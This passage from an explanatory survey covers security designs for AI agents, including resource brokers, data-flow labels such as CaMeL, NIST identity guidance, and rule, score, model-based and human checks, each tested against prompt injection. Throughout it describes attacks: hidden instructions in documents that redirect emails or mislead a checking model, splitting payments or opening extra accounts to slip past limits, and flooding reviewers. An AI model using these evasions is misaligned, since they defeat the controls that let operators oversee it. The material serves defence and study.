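The design has six steps. The agent proposes an acquisition, and the system reserves any money required and sends the order. The system quarantines the result in a vault that the agent cannot open. A component called a resolver then uses the provider's records to determine what the resource can do. If a detail is missing, the resolver must assume the broadest permission consistent with the evidence, or reject the resource if it cannot establish a limit. The system waits until this check is complete to decide whether to activate the resource.

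If the resource comes with a credential, the agent never receives it. Instead, the agent gets a reference that works only through a broker, a component that carries out permitted requests. The broker uses a permit valid for one action and checks it again when the action takes effect. In the `vol-7` example, this would protect against a change in permissions between the gateway's decision and the deletion.

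The activation decision considers the new resource together with those the agent already has. Let H be the set of active resources, x the new one and Φ the organisation's rule. The system activates x only if

Φ(H ∪ {x}) = true

Suppose an agent may be able to read sensitive data or publish on the internet, but not both. Then

Φ({read}) = true, Φ({publish}) = true, Φ({read, publish}) = false

Two separate lists of permitted resources would miss this problem, because each permission is acceptable alone.

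Spending limits can fail in a similar way. An agent allowed to run one helper program could open four free accounts under different names and start a helper in each without spending anything. Zhu and Wang's design counts all accounts under the same control together. It also doesn't treat a refund as proof that the agent has lost access, since a provider can return the money while the credential still works.

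In a further test, Zhu and Wang connected tool calls to Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Both legitimate requests succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. They also prove eight safety properties under assumptions that include authentic evidence from the provider and complete mediation. Because of the second assumption, the proofs do not cover an agent that can obtain or use a resource without going through the broker.

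Providers may not supply enough evidence. Zhu and Wang divided material from five outside sources into 32 units, and no single unit contained all the information their design needs. If a company rejected every resource with an incomplete description, its agents might be unable to buy much.

### Following data to its destination

The broker controls which resources an agent can use, so it would not stop the salary leak in the payroll example. Stopping that leak requires a record of where the email's text came from.

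*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, without reading any untrusted material. Another model extracts information from emails and documents but cannot call tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot directly add a step to the program.

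An ordinary piece of software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, and it passes the labels on to anything derived from that value. In simplified form, the payroll example would look like this:

```
salaries = read_file("salaries")     readers: HR staff
summary = summarise(salaries)        readers: HR staff
send_mail("supplier", summary)       refused: supplier is not in HR
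```

If a new value c combines values a and b, its permitted readers are

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A summary that drew on both the salary file and a public report would therefore remain restricted to HR staff. If the agent wrote a message about a late delivery without using the salary file, the message would not carry the restriction, and the agent could still send it to the same supplier. A block on all outside email would prevent the agent from sending that message.

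The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In the revised version of their paper, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without a defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much model input and output, which makes it slower and more expensive. These results are from 2025, and newer models may lose more or less of their usefulness under the same restrictions.

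CaMeL's guarantee covers how data may affect the agent's actions, not whether the data is true. An attacker who sends an invoice with a false amount can still get that amount into a report. The system also has difficulty with tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide which tools to use, which limits its use for some open-ended work.

Someone also has to write the rules for who may receive which data. Labels can be too restrictive, because a summary may keep its restriction even after the model has removed everything sensitive. They also stop being useful once data reaches a program that ignores them. For example, if the agent is allowed to save the summary to an ordinary shared folder, another agent could read it there without any record of where it came from.

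One aim of NIST's agent project is to track where prompts and data came from so that access rules can use this information, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. To use the information beyond a single agent, an organisation would need to pass it between tools as labels, and the services receiving the labels would have to interpret them in the same way.

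### NIST's guidance for agents

NIST began with a February 2026 concept paper in which Booth and colleagues asked how zero trust should apply to agents and whether access rules could change with an agent's circumstances. Responses to the paper helped shape the two posts that followed.

In the August post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies are repeating old identity mistakes with agents by letting them use people's passwords, giving them long-lived tokens and granting them overly broad permissions. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, with permissions and credentials that last only as long as needed. They think existing standards are a good starting point but will have to develop further.

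*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten tenets, which Booth wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should be accountable under its own identity, and organisations should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes are higher. Organisations should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and keep a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

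Two requirements favor putting at least one check outside the agent. Permission must be kept separate from the agent's own decisions, and the record must be protected, which is difficult on a machine where the agent can change the files. Neither requirement determines whether the outside check should be at a gateway or at the resource. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer for the same inputs.

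NIST acknowledges standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans to build demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series with example designs and instructions. Engineers will use commercially available products in a laboratory, as they did for the earlier zero-trust guide.

The project is less helpful to an organisation that receives requests from other people's agents. According to Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later work may. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that a business serving the public may struggle even to distinguish an agent from a person, especially if a customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that would connect an agent to its user, but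 they are still at an early stage.

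## Rules, scores, language models and people as the decision-maker, 2025–2026

Every checkpoint needs a decision-maker for the requests that reach it. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send the quarterly report to our accountant", and the agent asks to email the report to an address it has never used. The address may be correct, but it may also belong to the firm's previous accountant, or the agent may have copied it from a hidden instruction in a document.

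An organisation could leave the access decision to fixed rules, a risk score, a language model or a person. NIST's guidance for AI agents favours deterministic decisions, which suggests using rules.

### Fixed rules

*Before the Tool Call* describes the Open Agent Passport, a rule-based check that runs before every tool call. The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits. When the agent proposes a call, the software running the agent pauses the call and consults a policy engine. The engine verifies that the passport is valid and covers this kind of action, then applies the relevant rules, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients. It refuses any call that breaks a rule, and any call for which no rules exist for that kind of action. It also signs a record of each decision.

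The rules use only comparisons and list lookups, with no language model. An auditor who has the request, the passport and the rules in force at the time can therefore reproduce the decision exactly.

For the accountant's email, the engine would check whether the address is on the list of approved recipients. If the company has changed accountants and nobody has updated the list, the engine would refuse the new address and still accept the old one. It would also accept a supplier's address on the list, because no rule connects the list to what the user asked for.

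The system's author, Uchi Uchibeke, founded the company that develops it. He tested it in a public contest whose participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (about 75 per cent) under permissive rules and in none of 879 under the strictest rules. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate, but the rules still blocked it.

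However, the strictest rules gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0. Such rules block all transfers, including fraudulent ones, so the result is weak evidence about rules that must allow some payments. The contest did not measure wrongful refusals.

The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting network time. At that speed, 200 calls in sequence would add about 11 seconds. The engine evaluates each call separately, so it could miss a large payment that an agent splits into several small ones.

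### Risk scores

A score can take account of what the agent has already done. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tracks three quantities while an agent works: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. It sets a threshold for each from past harmless runs of similar tasks, normally at a level that 95 per cent of those runs stay within. If a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. The monitor then raises that threshold by half to avoid constantly interrupting the agent.

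RATION also has firm limits. Before the task starts, a language model extracts exact constraints from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a spending limit. Ordinary software then blocks any call that breaks one. Each type of task also has its own list of permitted tools.

If the user had typed the accountant's address, RATION could block an email to any other address. But "our accountant" gives it no address to extract, so the email would add one to the count of outside contacts whether the address was right or wrong. A high count can show that an agent is unusually busy, but it can't identify a wrong recipient.

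Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks:

| Collection | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Harmless tasks completed, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% and 16.5% | 80.7% and 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% and 1.4% | 68.3% and 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% and 0.0% | 86.0% and 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% and 0.0% | 77.8% and 80.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the firm limits. On AgentDyn, the limits taken from the user's request cut the attack success rate from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent. Adding the tool lists lowered it to 5.9 per cent, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4 per cent. In the telecom part of DTap, adding the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks.

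Attackers who tailored their text to RATION raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4 to as much as 15.7 per cent. They mainly exploited tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the two strongest kinds of attack succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time.

The paper gives no separate figure for wrongful refusals, but if there had been many, they would have lowered the share of harmless tasks completed. The largest drop was five percentage points, on AgentDyn, which has too few tasks to rule out chance. The paper reports the amount of text processed instead of delay, and RATION processed about a third more text on the telecom tasks.

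During the task, the monitor uses only stored limits and counts, so an auditor can repeat its decisions from the log. The organisation has to keep the limits as well as the log, because a language model extracted some of them and might extract different ones if run again.

Other systems score an agent on its own record, which can penalise it for unrelated work. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, found that frequent harmless activity in one area could raise an agent's risk score in a more sensitive area and cause wrongful refusals. For example, an agent that had sent many routine reminders might then be unable to email the accountant. Fernandez also tested groups of agents that made the same kind of request to a shared resource. Each agent was scored separately and got two approved actions before the system intervened, so ten agents could take twenty.

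### A language model that reads the policy

The main argument for using a language model is that someone or something has to interpret the words "our accountant". Nobody can write rules for every task in advance, and a model might handle a request that the rule-writers did not anticipate.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that users have to grant AI agents broad permissions even for specific tasks. Someone who wants one report sent to one person might have to let the agent send any email. The paper proposes treating the request itself as the authorization, which would cover only the actions needed for the task and leave no permission in place afterwards.

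*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds a historical reason to expect this to work. Organisations gave people permissions by role because no one could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a system can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

*Agentic-ZTA* gives the access decision itself to language models. One agent acts as the policy engine and consults up to eight specialists in areas such as identity, certificates, threats and device state. Each specialist receives the request and up to five relevant policies from its own collection, then returns a decision, a trust score, its confidence and its reasons. The policy engine combines these responses using the veto and weighted average described with the NIST trust algorithm. All the agents run on the same model, Llama 3.1, with different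 instructions. Khan and Syed's similarly named Agent-ZTA is an unrelated design for delegation chains.

The researchers built a simulated military network in which drones, sensors and command systems ask for access to one another. They tested 160 invented requests, half of which the system should have refused, and compared the result with the same policies written as ordinary if-then rules:

| | Language models | Fixed rules |
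|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 152 | 160 |
| Wrongly allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Wrongly refused | 5 | 0 |
| Time for one decision | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |

One table in the paper implies totals of 78 and 82 for the two halves instead of 80 each, probably because two entries are swapped. The number of errors is the same either way.

The comparison favours the rules because details such as a failed second factor or a missing update appear as separate fields in each request, which a rule can test directly. None of the 160 requests required interpreting a phrase like "our accountant". The test therefore shows that language models are a poor replacement for existing rules, but it doesn't measure how well the models perform where no rule exists.

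The delay rules out ordinary use for now. The 134 seconds were for a request the system allowed after consulting both core and supporting agents. An agent that made 200 such requests one after another would wait about seven and a half hours. The researchers ran the model without a graphics processor and expect better hardware to help substantially, but have not tested this.

The system records each agent's stated reasons and the policies it used, so an auditor can read them after a refusal. As with the PocketOS agent's explanation, though, those reasons may not describe what produced the decision. The researchers used settings that remove deliberate randomness, but they acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee the same answer to a repeated request, and they did not measure how often its answers change. In a load test, the system received one compliant request dozens of times and approved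 it every time, though this was an easy case.

### When the judge reads the attacker's text

A checking model is as open to prompt injection as the agent it judges, because it too reads instructions and untrusted text together. Suppose an attacker hides a sentence in a document, claiming that the accountant has moved to a new firm and that the security team has approved the new address. The agent reads the sentence and proposes the email. If a checking model uses the same document to check the address, the sentence can mislead it too. The checking model then becomes a confused deputy that misuses its authority to approve emails.

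Rose and colleagues raised this danger in 2020 in Section 5.7 of the NIST guide, which covers AI and other software agents that manage access in place of human administrators. They wrote that an attacker who could interact with such an agent might trick it into granting more access or doing something the attacker was not allowed to do. They added that the agent might have to give weaker proof of its identity than a person would, perhaps just a single key. They also expected automated systems to mistake harmless activity for attacks and miss real ones.

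*Agentic-ZTA* puts request details and retrieved policy text directly into each agent's prompt, and its tests did not include prompt injection. The paper argues that one compromised agent can block access but can't grant it alone. This protection is limited because the agents share one model and see much of the same request, so a sentence that misleads one may well mislead the rest.

Designers can restrict what the checking model sees. In *ToolFence* (2026), the checking model receives the user's request and the proposed call, with each value labeled as coming from the user, a tool's output or the agent's own model. An accountant's address copied from a document would be labeled as tool output, but the checking model would still have to decide whether a document is a good enough source for the address.

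*MetaPermit* (2026) uses a model to supply attributes for an access decision, such as whether the chosen tool directly serves the user's purpose, only supports it or is unrelated to it. If the system can't parse the model's output, it treats the request as high-risk and out of line with the user's wishes. This is a sensible default for garbled answers, but it doesn't catch wrong answers in the correct format, which a misled model may give. The model also receives the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain an attacker's text.

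### Human approval

If a request mentions "the accountant", the user is the person most likely to know who that is. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tests how much it helps to ask the user. Its system, IntentFlow, compares the values in a tool call, such as recipients, file paths and server addresses, with what the user requested. In one test of 30 harmless requests, IntentFlow completed 14 when it refused every case it could not resolve, and 28 when it asked the user instead.

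These figures assume that the user always answers correctly. The assumption matters most in another test, in which 50 wrong values came from trusted internal sources. In one case, the agent took the legal team's address from the company directory when the user had asked for their manager's. The version of IntentFlow that asks for confirmation sent 40 of the 50 cases to the user, and the researchers counted all 40 as blocked. A user who approved everything without reading would have let through all 40, or 80 per cent of the attacks, and a user who missed one in ten would have let through four.

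Repeated prompts make such mistakes more likely. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the user will face about one harmful request every four working weeks. Between harmful requests, approving without reading saves time and causes no trouble. An attacker can also deliberately flood reviewers with plausible requests to wear them out. Zhu and Wang (2026) list this threat in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* and recommend limiting the rate of requests.

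Neither team tested real reviewers, so their results don't show how often people wrongly approve requests. An organisation could measure its own rate by planting a few harmless test requests with obviously wrong recipients and counting how often reviewers approve them.

The design of the approval prompt probably matters too. If the agent writes the description the user sees, a hijacked agent can describe a stranger as the accountant. The enforcement point should instead display the exact address and where it came from. The call could also change after approval. IntentFlow guards against this by computing a short fingerprint of the approved call and comparing it with the fingerprint of the call about to run.

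Approval may take a few seconds if the user is at the screen, or all night if the agent works while the user sleeps. A log can record who approved the email and what information they had, but nobody can rerun the decision and expect the same answer.

### Models that may narrow the rules but never widen them

A combined design can use a model's interpretation without letting it grant new access. In Zhu and Wang's system, the agent may do only what both the fixed rules and a model's reading of the user's request allow:

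permitted now = permitted by the rules ∩ permitted by the model's reading

The model may interpret the request using only the user's own message, not attachments, web pages or tool results. It produces a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action, the resources and any amounts the request covers. A gateway then hides tools the task doesn't need and checks each call against the certificate and the rules. If a user asked to delete duplicate records, the first certificate would cover finding them, and a second would allow deletion only after the user had chosen which ones to delete.

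If the company's rules allow email to ten outside firms, the certificate might narrow that to the accountant alone. A mistaken or manipulated reading could leave all ten available but could not add an eleventh. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the company's rules, since an email to the wrong one of the ten would still do harm.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with three openly available models, using invented tasks. In 198 trials, the request was an attack or ambiguous. The system carried out no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In the other 108 trials, the request was harmless. The system completed none of these tasks outright, but it turned 36 into drafts that awaited approval. Most of the rest failed because the agent's model produced malformed calls. Depending on the model, 95 per cent of trials finished within about 10 to 50 seconds.

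A system has had little opportunity to do harm if it completes no harmless tasks either. In a separate test with prepared requests, the fixed controls also prevented every unsafe action without certificates, because they turned risky changes into drafts. Adding certificates hid unnecessary tools and blocked unsafe requests before they became drafts for someone to review.

In another test, the models identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of requests, but the exact resources in only 18 to 58 per cent. For the accountant's email, a model would recognise that the user wants to send something but often fail to restrict where. When Zhu and Wang reanalysed the 306 trials with stricter checks on the certificates, the 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but the number of harmless drafts also fell, from 36 to 15.

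Ameur and colleagues report better results for IntentFlow, which allows a value only if the user's request authorises it and its source passes fixed rules. It blocked all 50 attacks that used wrong values from trusted sources and completed 50 matching harmless tasks. A check of the source alone let all 50 attacks through. In a larger set of 200 attacks, 24 succeeded against IntentFlow, all by altering content such as an email's subject line. An attacker could still put a fraudulent message into an email sent to the right person.

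The results probably differ mainly because Ameur and colleagues supplied correct records of what the user wanted, while Zhu and Wang's models had to produce their own. When Ameur and colleagues had a live model produce the records for 400 tasks, no decision changed, but they acknowledge that those tasks were too easy to test how well the model understood what the user wanted. IntentFlow also relies on a manually maintained directory that translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. If the accountant's entry is out of date, IntentFlow will authorise the old address.

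A checker that can only accept or refuse a call can also block legitimate work. If the agent proposes to send the report to both the accountant and a former adviser, a refusal stops the email to the accountant too. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the planning model no tools. For each step, the model submits a goal, an exact quotation from the user and a proposed scope. Software checks the submission's form, and then a small trusted model compares it with the user's words and writes the tool call itself, leaving out anything the user didn't ask for. When the planning model added unrequested work, this design completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, against 16 of 30 with a reviewer that could only refuse whole commands.

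The remaining errors involved requests like the one about the accountant, where the user's words could refer to several things. The planning model sometimes chose the wrong one, and the trusted model could not correct the choice because it can't see the files and accounts involved. Telling it to decline when unsure made no difference. Keeping the trusted model away from those files protects it from hostile text, but also denies it the information it needs to work out what the user meant.

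*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests reducing the risk of using such evidence by separating the identification of a recipient from the authorisation to contact one. The user has authorised one email to one accountant. A contract in the company's files may help to identify the accounting firm, but it cannot authorise a second recipient. An attacker who can alter the contract could still redirect the email, so the system should also require the address to be on a list that the agent cannot change. If two accountants are on the list, the system still has to ask the user.
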